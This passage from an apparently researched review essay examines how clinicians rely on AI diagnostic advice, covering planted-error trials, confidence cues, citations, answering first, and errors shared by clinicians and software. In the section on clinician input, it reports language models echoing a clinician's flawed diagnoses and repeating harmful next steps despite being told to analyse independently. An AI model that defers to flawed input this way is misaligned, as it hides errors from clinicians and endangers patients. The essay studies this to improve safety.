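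Always following the AI would have given the right answer in 1,384 of these 1,953 cases, more than twice as many as the dermatologists got right. The dermatologists avoided most of the harm that wrong advice could have done, but they also missed most of the benefit of correct advice. This experiment is therefore also evidence against the second premise, even though it found the opposite behaviour from the mammography study.

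### Why the results differ

The doctors' specialties probably explain part of the contrast. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study, gave general practitioners a similar task, diagnosing skin lesions before and after seeing a fictitious AI's conclusion. Correct diagnoses rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the AI was right, but fell by 24 points when it was wrong, even as the doctors became slightly more confident. General practitioners see far fewer suspicious lesions than dermatologists do, so they have less reason to prefer their own opinion.

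Experience has a similar effect within a specialty. The most experienced readers resisted wrong advice best in both the mammography and the aneurysm studies. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants with more than ten years of experience showed a larger difference in trust between right and wrong advice, although this finding was exploratory. But experience can also make people less willing to take any advice. Among the dermatologists, those with more experience relied less on the AI, which is a disadvantage when the AI is usually right.

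Anchoring on a first answer may also have helped the dermatologists resist the wrong advice, since they answered before seeing it, unlike the mammography readers and the nurses. But the order cannot fully explain the difference, because the general practitioners also answered first and still followed the wrong advice.

The studies also differed in how hard the advice was to check. A dermatologist can compare the AI's answer with the lesion on the screen and with similar lesions they remember. The physicians in the treatment experiments had to keep a running count of recoveries in four groups of patients, treated and untreated under each label. Sánchez hypothesizes that a language model's diagnosis is especially hard to check because checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching the diagnosis independently. The results fit this hypothesis only in part. Radiologists also had the mammograms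 on the screen, yet most followed the wrong category. Choudhury and colleagues found some support for the hypothesis, since participants' trust separated right from wrong advice less well in cases they found difficult.

Awe of machines seems a less likely explanation. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels, so warning clinicians not to trust computers may not address the cause.

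None of these experiments varied specialism, order and ease of checking independently, so their relative importance is unknown. A hospital can't assume that its clinicians will behave like the dermatologists or like the nurses. Even within one hospital, the same program might mislead trainees while consultants ignore it.

### Planted errors and real ones

A common objection to these experiments is that the advice is wrong far too often. It was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms, half of the altered diagnostic cases and 52% of the nurses' cases. Sánchez notes that the error rate in the mammography study far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, and concludes that the study shows radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in routine screening.

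The objection is right about the total number of mistakes. Among the inexperienced radiologists, accuracy across the 40 test mammograms works out to about 62%. If they responded the same way to a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, their accuracy would be about 77%.

Clinicians might respond differently to wrong advice in ordinary practice, where errors are rarer than in experiments and therefore harder to catch. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024) reports this effect in a series of visual search experiments and compares it with the well-known difficulty of finding rare targets. Participants who noticed fewer of a model's errors also overestimated its accuracy, which gave them less reason to look for more. In an experiment with many planted errors, clinicians see repeated evidence that the system is unreliable, so they may appear more vigilant than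 they would be on an ordinary day.

Invented figures show how both points can be true. Suppose one program is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases and clinicians accept half of its wrong advice. A better program is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, but clinicians have stopped looking for errors and accept 90% of its wrong advice.

| | Wrong advice | Errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate program | 300 | 150 | 150 |
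| More accurate program | 20 | 2 | 18 |

Patients are much safer with the second program, provided its errors are no more serious, but almost all of that safety comes from the software. Clinicians review the advice to protect patients when it is wrong, but they catch only two errors, so their judgement adds little protection.

When a program is accurate, clinicians may reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises research showing that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. If clinicians overrode just 5% of the second program's 980 correct recommendations, they would add 49 mistakes, more than the 18 errors they accepted. Which kind of mistake matters more would depend on how serious each is.

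Not all deployed systems are accurate. Hundreds of US hospitals were running the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88% of its alerts were false, a higher rate of wrong advice than in any of the experiments with planted errors. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and in those cases clinicians had no alert to question.

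## What helps clinicians judge advice case by case

A useful aid would raise RAIR, the uptake of correct advice, without lowering RSR, the resistance to wrong advice. It can do this only if what the clinician sees differs between correct and wrong advice. Developers have tried accuracy figures, warning colours, citations and explanations. Researchers have also had clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

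### Accuracy overall and on similar cases

A local reliability signal shows clinicians how well the system did on past cases that resemble the current one, whereas a statement of its overall accuracy is the same for every patient.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared both with other formats. The researchers asked 272 American adults to judge from a short profile whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and four groups saw recommendations from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers produced the local figure by training a second model on the AI's mistakes, using it to group the profiles, and showing the share of each group that the AI had classified correctly.

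| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's recommendation alone | 79.0% |
| Recommendation and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Recommendation and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Recommendation and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. The ordinary confidence score did at least as well as the local figure. The local figure beat the bare recommendation by 2.5 points, or one more right answer in 40, but with about 55 people in each group, chance could explain that difference.

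*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by Wang, Behzad and three colleagues, draws lessons for physicians from a 272-person comparison that matches this one. Its abstract describes the local signal as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the results in *Beyond Predictions* give little support for that. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 profiles. The confidence score and the local figure were both below 80% for four of these, which was a fair warning, but both were misleadingly high for the other four. The percentages below are what the study's regressions imply for a participant of average age who got eight of the ten practice cases right.

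| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice, figures low | Followed wrong advice, figures high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| With confidence score | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| With accuracy on similar people | 97% | 47% | 91% |

Both figures helped people reject the errors they flagged and made people more likely to accept the errors they missed. The local figure misled people slightly less than the confidence score did, but Behzad and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. The study could not test whether the local figure can warn of errors that the confidence score misses, because they chose profiles for which both figures fell on the same side of 80%. In a hospital, the local figure might provide such a warning, for example by showing that low sepsis scores given with high confidence are often wrong for patients whose heart medication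 slows the pulse.

It is unknown whether these findings carry over to physicians. The participants were lay people with an average age of 37, and the researchers chose income prediction because, unlike diagnosis, it needs no expertise. Participants also learned the right answer after every profile, and few clinicians would get that kind of practice in using the figures. The overall figure would probably fail to help physicians too, because it is the same for every patient and so cannot distinguish one from another. The local figure is less certain to help them. A physician may already know which patients the software handles badly, or may discount the figure because she believes her patient is different.

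Research with non-clinicians also supports the general idea. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested the effect of telling people how a model performed on particular subgroups. Across three tasks and 225 participants, these descriptions could help people both correct the model's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. But someone has to find the subgroups first. In Behzad and colleagues' study, the model trained to predict the AI's mistakes was right only 66% of the time on data where guessing would have scored 50%.

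Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, measured how much the benefit of AI advice depends on accurate confidence labels. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right about half of them. Each recommendation was labelled high, medium or low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the label matched the quality of the advice, and by two points where it did not. When correct advice was labelled low confidence, participants whose first answer was wrong mostly rejected it.

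Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but these labels were more reliable than calibration requires, because high confidence always went with a right answer and low confidence with a wrong one. A system calibrated in the usual sense is wrong in one of every ten cases in which it is 90% confident. That case looks the same to the clinician as the other nine, and it is the kind of case that misled these participants.

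### A traffic light for doubtful advice

After their earlier trial with planted errors, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their 72 physicians had all trained in using language models. As before, each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, but now everyone's advice contained planted errors in three cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and coloured light for each recommendation. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

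This is the best evidence that a cue can help physicians in particular, and the gain is worthwhile. Planted errors lowered reasoning scores by 14 points in the earlier trial, so the cues may have recovered about half of such a loss, although the two trials used different models and participants. The new trial tested the accuracy statement and the light together, so it cannot separate their effects. Its main score also averages results for sound and unsound advice, so it does not show whether physicians rejected more errors, made better use of good recommendations, or thought harder when they saw a warning.

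According to the trial's registration, the light depends on the mean of the confidence ratings that three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) give the recommendation. It is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if the mean is 100%, and orange in between.

One of the three raters is therefore the model that gave the advice. That matters little for planted errors, because a model that would have answered correctly has a good chance of noticing that someone has changed the answer. But GPT-5.1 will probably rate its own mistakes highly. The other two models may make the same mistakes, particularly if the illness presents unusually or the notes leave out something important. For example, if the record given to all three models omits the patient's blood thinner, they may all approve a dangerous plan.

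Averaging can also hide disagreement between the models. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If two models report 100% confidence and the third reports 75%, the mean is 91.7% and the light is orange, even though the third rating is well below 90%. Sound advice will often get an orange light too, because green requires 100% confidence from all three models.

The trial made the light look more dependable than it would be in a clinic, because half of the trial's recommendations were wrong. If red appears for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, then nine in ten red lights are justified when half the advice is wrong. If only 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the same light would produce 45 justified warnings and 95 false ones, and would miss five errors. Physicians might learn to dismiss it.

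### Citations that seem to support the answer

A citation seems a better aid than a colour because the clinician can read the source and judge it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using a system called CORA. CORA searches guidelines and a dermatology textbook, repeats the search if it rates the results insufficient, and answers with links to the passages it used. Its answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital could run on its own computers.

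Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They rated whether each source contained enough information to support CORA's answer and chose whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

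RAIR was 64.3% and RSR 64.6%. Both rates varied greatly with how physicians rated the sources.

| Physician's rating of the sources | Adopted right advice (RAIR) | Resisted wrong advice (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All disagreements | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

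When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues call this "grounding miscalibration", meaning that apparent support does not reliably match whether the answer is correct. They suggest that a source on the right disease or drug can make an answer look verified without showing that the answer is correct.

The 34.8% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 17.2% to 52.6%, and the citations may not have caused the difference. Every answer came with sources, and nobody randomized their quality. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician whom the answer had already persuaded may have rated them generously, while one who was sure of her own answer may have rated them harshly. This could produce the same pattern even if the citations had no influence.

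The physicians' behaviour also looks more reasonable in light of the counts. Where they saw support and disagreed with CORA, it was right in 121 of 144 decisions, or 84%. Following it was reasonable, and anyone who follows an informative but imperfect sign will resist wrong advice less often when the sign is present. Where they saw no support, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 disagreements. Physicians resisted wrong advice best in this group, with an RSR of 92.0%, but they ended with only 40 right answers, compared with the 50 they would have had by always following CORA. They were right to treat missing support as a warning but gave it too much weight, at least if all errors matter equally.

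Physicians' judgments of whether CORA's answers were supported helped detect errors but missed many of them. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the rest. These percentages correspond to 24 wrong answers, 11 of which appeared to have support, so rejecting every answer that appeared unsupported would still have let almost half of the errors through.

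The study made checking easier than it usually is. Physicians had to rate every source before continuing, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. On a busy ward, a physician may see that an answer has references and never open them. The questions also came from the 45% of a larger set for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient. No group saw the answers without citations, so the 11.8-point gain may have come more from the answers themselves, or from a second look at the question, than from the sources.

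Chanda and colleagues propose that systems should flag a weak search, indicate whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, and require an explicit check before a physician changes her answer. The first two would give physicians more information. The check could easily prevent more corrections than mistakes, since physicians in this study changed from wrong to right 110 times and from right to wrong 23 times.

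### Explanations

An explanation should help if it exposes a mistake the clinician can see for herself. If image-reading software diagnoses pneumonia and highlights a metal clip outside the lung, the radiologist knows to ignore the diagnosis. If the software highlights a real shadow but misinterprets it, the explanation only draws her attention to the evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

Experiments have found that explanations can help clinicians judge AI advice but can also encourage over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and the quality and relevance of explanations was one influence on that match. One of these studies varied whether the advice was right, and clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But three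 of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI, made radiologists defer faster to its diagnoses, whether right or wrong.

Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians' prior attitude to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than explanations did. Prior attitudes influenced whether clinicians accepted the advice in ten of 11 studies, and wrong advice lowered performance in nine of ten.

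Some software highlights evidence in the record while the clinician is still deciding. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that underlines descriptions of autism-related behaviour in a child's notes and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians made 84 decisions, half of them with the tool. They were right 57% of the time with it and 67% without it, but the difference was not significant.

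When the tool was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. The published percentages imply that these results rest on only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians, so they add little to the warning from mammography about inexperienced readers. It is more worrying that clinicians were highly confident whether the tool was right or wrong, because a clinician who feels sure has little reason to seek a second opinion.

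### Answering before seeing the advice

A clinician who commits to an answer before seeing the software's advice has examined the evidence independently, so she can more easily notice when the advice conflicts with her answer. But she may then defend her answer against good advice.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) is the most direct test, and its participants were student teachers in China. They chose a teaching plan and a rationale for each of 12 classroom situations. The AI recommendations were right for six situations and misleading for the other six. One group answered before seeing each recommendation, and the other saw it from the start. When the advice was misleading, the group that answered first had 1.91 times the other group's odds of a right final answer (95% interval 1.41 to 2.59). When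 the advice was right, it had 0.82 times the other group's odds (0.60 to 1.13), a result compatible with no reduction in the odds but also with a substantial one.

Whether it is worthwhile to have people answer before seeing the advice depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose people who see the advice from the start are right 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. With Yan's two odds ratios, answering first would change these figures to about 77% and 56%. Overall accuracy would rise by about six points in an experiment where half the advice is wrong, but fall by more than two points with a system that is wrong 5% of the time. On these assumptions, answering first improves accuracy only if more than about one piece of advice in six is wrong. A hospital might still accept some loss of accuracy if answering first prevented the dangerous errors.

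Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's advice often keep their answer when the advice disagrees. Cabitza and colleagues' participants did so in 72% of disagreements, with rates ranging from 56% for spinal X-rays to 87% for knee MRI. No comparison group saw the advice first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared physicians answering before the AI with physicians answering after it, using 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. After both had given an opinion, the system listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI did. The three-point difference was not significant, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better (95% interval 1.1% to 16%) on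 the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

This trial planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group of physicians, so the trial mainly measured how well physicians used good advice. It shows the possible downside of answering first but could show little of the protection that Yan found. Even so, among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted the AI, although they rose in 36%.

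The trial also revealed that when the software received the physician's first answer along with the case, its supposedly independent analysis tended to repeat that answer. In a sample of cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A physician could mistake this repetition for confirmation. To prevent this, the software should complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

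Clinicians who form their own opinion first may still fail to tell good advice from bad. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, found that medical professionals shifted their judgements about halfway towards the AI's predictions, and that the pull was significant however accurate the system was. Küper and colleagues' dermatologists answered first and then adopted only 10% of the correct advice they needed, while the physicians using CORA, who also answered first, adopted 64%. The dermatologists classified images and the physicians answered written questions with sources to read, so the comparison does not show why the rates differed. It does show that reliance can vary widely even when clinicians answer first.

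### The remaining distance

None of these aids has made reliance right in every case. CORA was one of the more successful examples, and its published counts show how far it fell short.

| | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always following CORA | 644 | 87.5% |
| The right choice in every disagreement | 692 | 94.0% |

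The physicians achieved about half of the improvement available to them. They missed 84 right answers, 61 by rejecting right advice, 17 by accepting wrong advice, and six by abandoning a right answer that CORA had also given. Physicians with the aid did worse than the software alone, even though they knew the answers to 48 questions that it got wrong.

Better software might have achieved more than better reliance. GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, scored 92.7% without any citations on the 2,207 questions from which the researchers drew their sample. That is close to the 94.0% that perfect reliance on CORA would have given. However, the questions come from public tests that may have been in GPT-5's training data. With CORA's search added, GPT-5 scored 80.5% on open-ended questions from newly published cases.

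Accuracy figures, lights and citations each flag some errors and miss others, and training clinicians to read them cannot change that. A clinician who responds sensibly to these cues will still accept many of the errors they miss. A cue could identify every error only if a machine could already detect them all, in which case the developer could correct or withhold the advice before a clinician saw it. Clinicians add protection when they use what they know about the patient to catch errors that neither the advice nor the cue reveals. But in 44 of the 736 decisions with CORA, both the advice and the physician's first answer were wrong, so even perfect reliance would have left the error in place.

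## Errors that remain when reliance is right

The third premise of the argument is that patients are safe when clinicians follow the right advice. But even if a hospital's clinicians resolved every disagreement with the software correctly, its patients would still face some risk of harm. No improvement in how clinicians respond to advice could remove this residual risk.

### Errors that clinicians and software share

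Choosing well between two answers does not help when both are wrong, so perfect reliance still left 50 errors in the invented set of 1,000 X-rays. A hospital cannot work out how many errors its clinicians and software share from their accuracy alone. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that one of two equally accurate models may err on the cases that clinicians get wrong, while the other gets those cases right.

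They propose that each hospital test unaided clinicians and the model on the same cases before adopting it. They use invented results for 1,000 cases to illustrate what this audit would reveal.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 95 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, they would coincide in about seven cases, but they coincide in 15. Perfect reliance would cut the clinicians' error rate from 9.5% to 1.5%, but it would still leave 15 patients with a wrong answer that neither the clinician nor the model flags.

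A clinician and a model can err on the same cases even if they reason in completely different ways, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are hard, and the clinician and the model each get half of them wrong. Each also gets 5% of the other 900 wrong, which makes 95 errors each. Even if their errors are independent within each group of cases, both will be wrong on about 27 cases, three times the nine expected if their errors were independent across all 1,000.

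Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*. They compared eight physicians, four recent language models and a commercial system, Doctorina, on 150 synthetic primary-care consultations in Polish. Doctorina's developer employs most of the researchers. In eight cases, all five AI systems ranked a wrong diagnosis first. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened in about one case in a thousand. In seven of the eight, every physician who saw the case was also wrong, although physicians were right 57% of the time overall.

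Only one or two physicians saw each case, and the diagnosis counted as correct was the one the case's designers had chosen. If some of those choices were debatable, not all seven cases involved real errors. Still, the result suggests that asking several AI systems for a second opinion may not help with the cases that physicians get wrong.

In other cases, AI and human readers make different mistakes. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 breast cancers on which they disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. Differences like this make good reliance valuable. But the study included only cancers that either the AI or the human readers found, so it could not count those that both missed.

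Measuring the overlap precisely takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, accepting a model only if there is enough data to be confident that it shares fewer than 1.2 times as many errors with clinicians as chance would produce. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent of clinicians' errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit of a language model on its own cases.

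### When the clinician steers the software

A language model that reads the clinician's opinion before giving its own can create new shared errors. Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 configurations. The configurations differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering.

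Each model answered each case 20 times under each of three conditions. In one, it received only the case. In another, it also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and sensible next steps. In the third, the list lacked the right diagnosis, and the next steps were ones an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest. The models were instructed to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

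The models included the correct diagnosis in their own lists an average of 20.4 percentage points more often with expert input and 5.4 points less often with flawed input. The drop with flawed input was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations and reached 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model tested.

The models also repeated harmful next steps from the flawed input. Clinicians had rated each step by the worst harm it might cause. The table shows the average share of these steps that a model repeated.

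| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 answers | Repeated in more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The models might have suggested a few of these steps anyway. Overlap with the harmful steps rose by at most half a percentage point for Gemini 3 Pro and by 34 points for GPT-4o, compared with what each model proposed alone.

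The effect on shared errors is clearest when the physician needs help. Suppose a physician has not thought of the right diagnosis in 200 of 1,000 cases. In Lopez and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with its reasoning turned off included the right diagnosis 75.5% of the time working alone and 65.1% of the time after flawed input. At those rates, the right diagnosis would be missing from both lists in 49 of the 200 cases if the model worked alone, and in about 70 if it read the physician's reasoning first. In the additional 21 cases, the physician loses a disagreement that could have alerted them, and the advice no longer contains a right answer to rely on.

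Ordinary accuracy figures could hide this loss. If the physician's reasoning is sound in the other 800 cases and the average effects in the study apply, the model's overall accuracy rises by about 15 points. But the model improves only in cases where the physician already had the answer, and it gets worse in the rest.

Lopez and colleagues wrote the flawed input themselves and did not test how clinicians would react to the answers. But real physicians' opinions also influenced the models' answers. When Lopez and colleagues tested GPT-4o on cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, its list shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's in 8.3% of runs without the physician's answer in the input, and in 79.4% with it.

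This kind of shared error is at least partly avoidable. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost no accuracy after flawed input. Adding a statement that the clinician was unsure removed the loss in correct diagnoses for two of the three models tested and more than offset it for the third. Letting the software finish its analysis first would also help, though the hard cases would remain.

### What neither party mentions

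When software flags nothing, the clinician has no advice to accept or reject. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied what happens when a first reader leaves a cancer unmarked. The first reader was either a radiologist or an AI. The second reader was a radiologist, who saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

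The second reader missed the cancer in 13 of 316 readings (4%) when the first reader had marked it, and in 32 of 52 (62%) when the first reader had not. In 32 of the 45 final misses, the first reader had also missed the cancer. These figures combine human and AI first readers.

The difference may have arisen because the absence of a mark discouraged the second reader from looking, which would be automation bias, or because the cancer was so faint that the reader would have missed it anyway. The earlier English study, in which readers found fewer cancers with AI prompts than without them, shows that automation bias can happen. Only cancers that the reader would have missed anyway count as residual risk, and this study cannot separate them from those missed through automation bias.

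Written advice can omit something important even when everything it includes is correct. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), physicians rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases drawn from primary-care doctors' questions to specialists, and the researchers then checked which actions AI systems recommended. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A physician could confirm that every item in such advice is correct and still miss a test the patient needs.

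The scoring was strict and may have exaggerated the problem. It often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. The advice was also better than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

Better reliance could prevent some omissions. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote plans for these cases. Physicians did better with AI, but often under-relied on it by leaving out good recommendations it had made. If they had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the AI did. The remaining risk comes from necessary actions that neither the physician nor the AI thought of.

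### When the most likely answer is not enough

Even when the clinician and the software agree on the most likely diagnosis, acting on it can be wrong. Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of having a disease. If the physician does nothing, the expected harm is *p* times the harm of missing the disease. If the physician acts, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) times the harm of acting needlessly. The two are equal at the threshold *p**:

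*p** × harm of missed disease = (1 − *p**) × harm of needless action

*p** = harm of needless action / (harm of needless action + harm of missed disease)

The physician should act if the probability is above *p**. This is Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains and extends. The "harm of missed disease" here means the harm that acting would have prevented, because some patients do badly even with treatment. The formula matches ordinary medical practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

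If missing a blood clot in the lung is 50 times worse than doing a needless scan, a physician should order the scan when the patient's risk of a clot is above 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose the software advises that a patient has no clot, and this advice is correct 97% of the time. The patient's risk is then 3%, so the physician should still order the scan. The table compares scanning with not scanning for 1,000 such patients, assuming that the scan finds every clot.

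| Physician's choice | Missed clots | Needless scans | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice and stop | 30 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Scan everyone | 0 | 970 | 970 |

If a physician agreed with the software that a clot was unlikely and ended each work-up for that reason, 30 people would go home with a clot, and measures based on disagreement would detect no problem. If she scanned everyone, she might seem to ignore advice that was right 970 times, but she can accept that a clot is unlikely and still order the scan.

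The ratio of 50 to one is assumed but plausible. About half of untreated lung clots recur within three months, according to *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism*. Scans also do harm, and *How Much Overtesting Is Needed to Safely Exclude a Diagnosis?* cites radiation as one reason not to scan everyone with a suspected clot.

*PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* reports a risk threshold of 1.8%, calculated by Pauker and Kassirer's method, below which physicians should not order even the blood test that can lead to a scan. The PERC rule is a checklist of eight signs. In its original study, 1.4% of the patients it cleared had a clot. That is below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5% to 3%, so the study did not firmly establish that the remaining risk was low enough, even for a simple checklist.

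Djulbegovic and colleagues also let the threshold depend on how each patient weighs the harms of treatment and disease. If a patient minds a needless scan twice as much as the example assumes, the threshold rises to 2/52, or 3.8%. Stopping at a 3% risk then becomes reasonable, even though the software's accuracy has not changed.

A different formula applies when software predicts an event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as another clot in someone who has already had one. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, the classic formula can then count the same event twice, once as the disease and once as its harm. Instead, the threshold is the risk of harm from treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents, so a physician can't get it from a risk score alone, even a perfectly calibrated one. If a blood thinner causes a bleed as serious as a clot in 2% of patients and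 prevents 80% of new clots, the threshold is 2.5%. If it prevents only 40%, the threshold is 5%.

### How accurate the software would have to be

One response to the remaining errors is to require a minimum accuracy. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, used a simulation to estimate the accuracy that nurses would need from AI. Its main equation calculates the share of decisions that go wrong:

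error = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

In the model, reliance rises with the AI's accuracy and the task's complexity and falls with the nurse's experience. For a new nurse doing a complex task with an AI that is 90% accurate, reliance is 94%, so the error rate is 0.94 × 0.10, or 9.4%.

| Nurse and task | Accuracy needed for under 5% error | Under 10% error | Under 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience, complex task | 95% | 89% | 78% |
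| Ten years' experience, simple task | 91% | 81% | 54% |

These figures depend on strong assumptions. Tajima estimated the link between accuracy and reliance from nine data points in three experiments, in which 3,502 people recruited online predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and complexity rather than estimating them, so the finding that new nurses need more accurate software for complex tasks largely follows from those assumptions. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative and calls for tests with nurses.

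The main equation also assumes that nurses who override the AI are always right, but a second version drops this assumption. If new nurses doing a complex task are right in only 60% of their overrides, the AI accuracy needed to keep errors below 10% rises slightly, from 89% to 92%. Experienced nurses doing simple tasks override the AI more often, so their own mistakes add more to the error rate. If they are right in 80% of their overrides, they make errors in 8.6% of decisions even with a perfect AI.

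Nurses in the main model are just as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice. A nurse who follows almost all advice makes almost as many errors as the AI, so an error rate below 10% requires an AI that is about 90% accurate. With perfect reliance, the only remaining errors would be in cases that both the nurse and the AI get wrong. If an AI is 78% accurate and the nurse knows the right answer in three-quarters of the cases it gets wrong, perfect reliance leaves an error rate of 5.5%. A 90% accurate AI would leave a higher error rate, 10%, if the nurse also failed in every case it got wrong.

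The simulation also counts all errors equally, so meeting a minimum accuracy cannot show that the software is safe, though the minimum can be a useful first check for a hospital.

### An average that hides a group

Accuracy can also differ greatly between groups of patients. Suppose software is correct for 95% of 900 patients and 45% of another 100, perhaps because those 100 take a medication that changes the signs the software uses. Its overall accuracy is then 90% (855 + 45 = 900 correct answers out of 1,000).

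Suppose the software is right for 855 of 900 patients in one group and 45 of 100 in another, which is 90% overall. A clinician who expects it to be right 90% of the time is correct about the average but greatly overestimates its accuracy for the smaller group, where a coin toss would do better on a yes-or-no question. If the clinician working alone is right 80% of the time in both groups, always following the software gives 900 correct answers, while following it only for the larger group gives 935.

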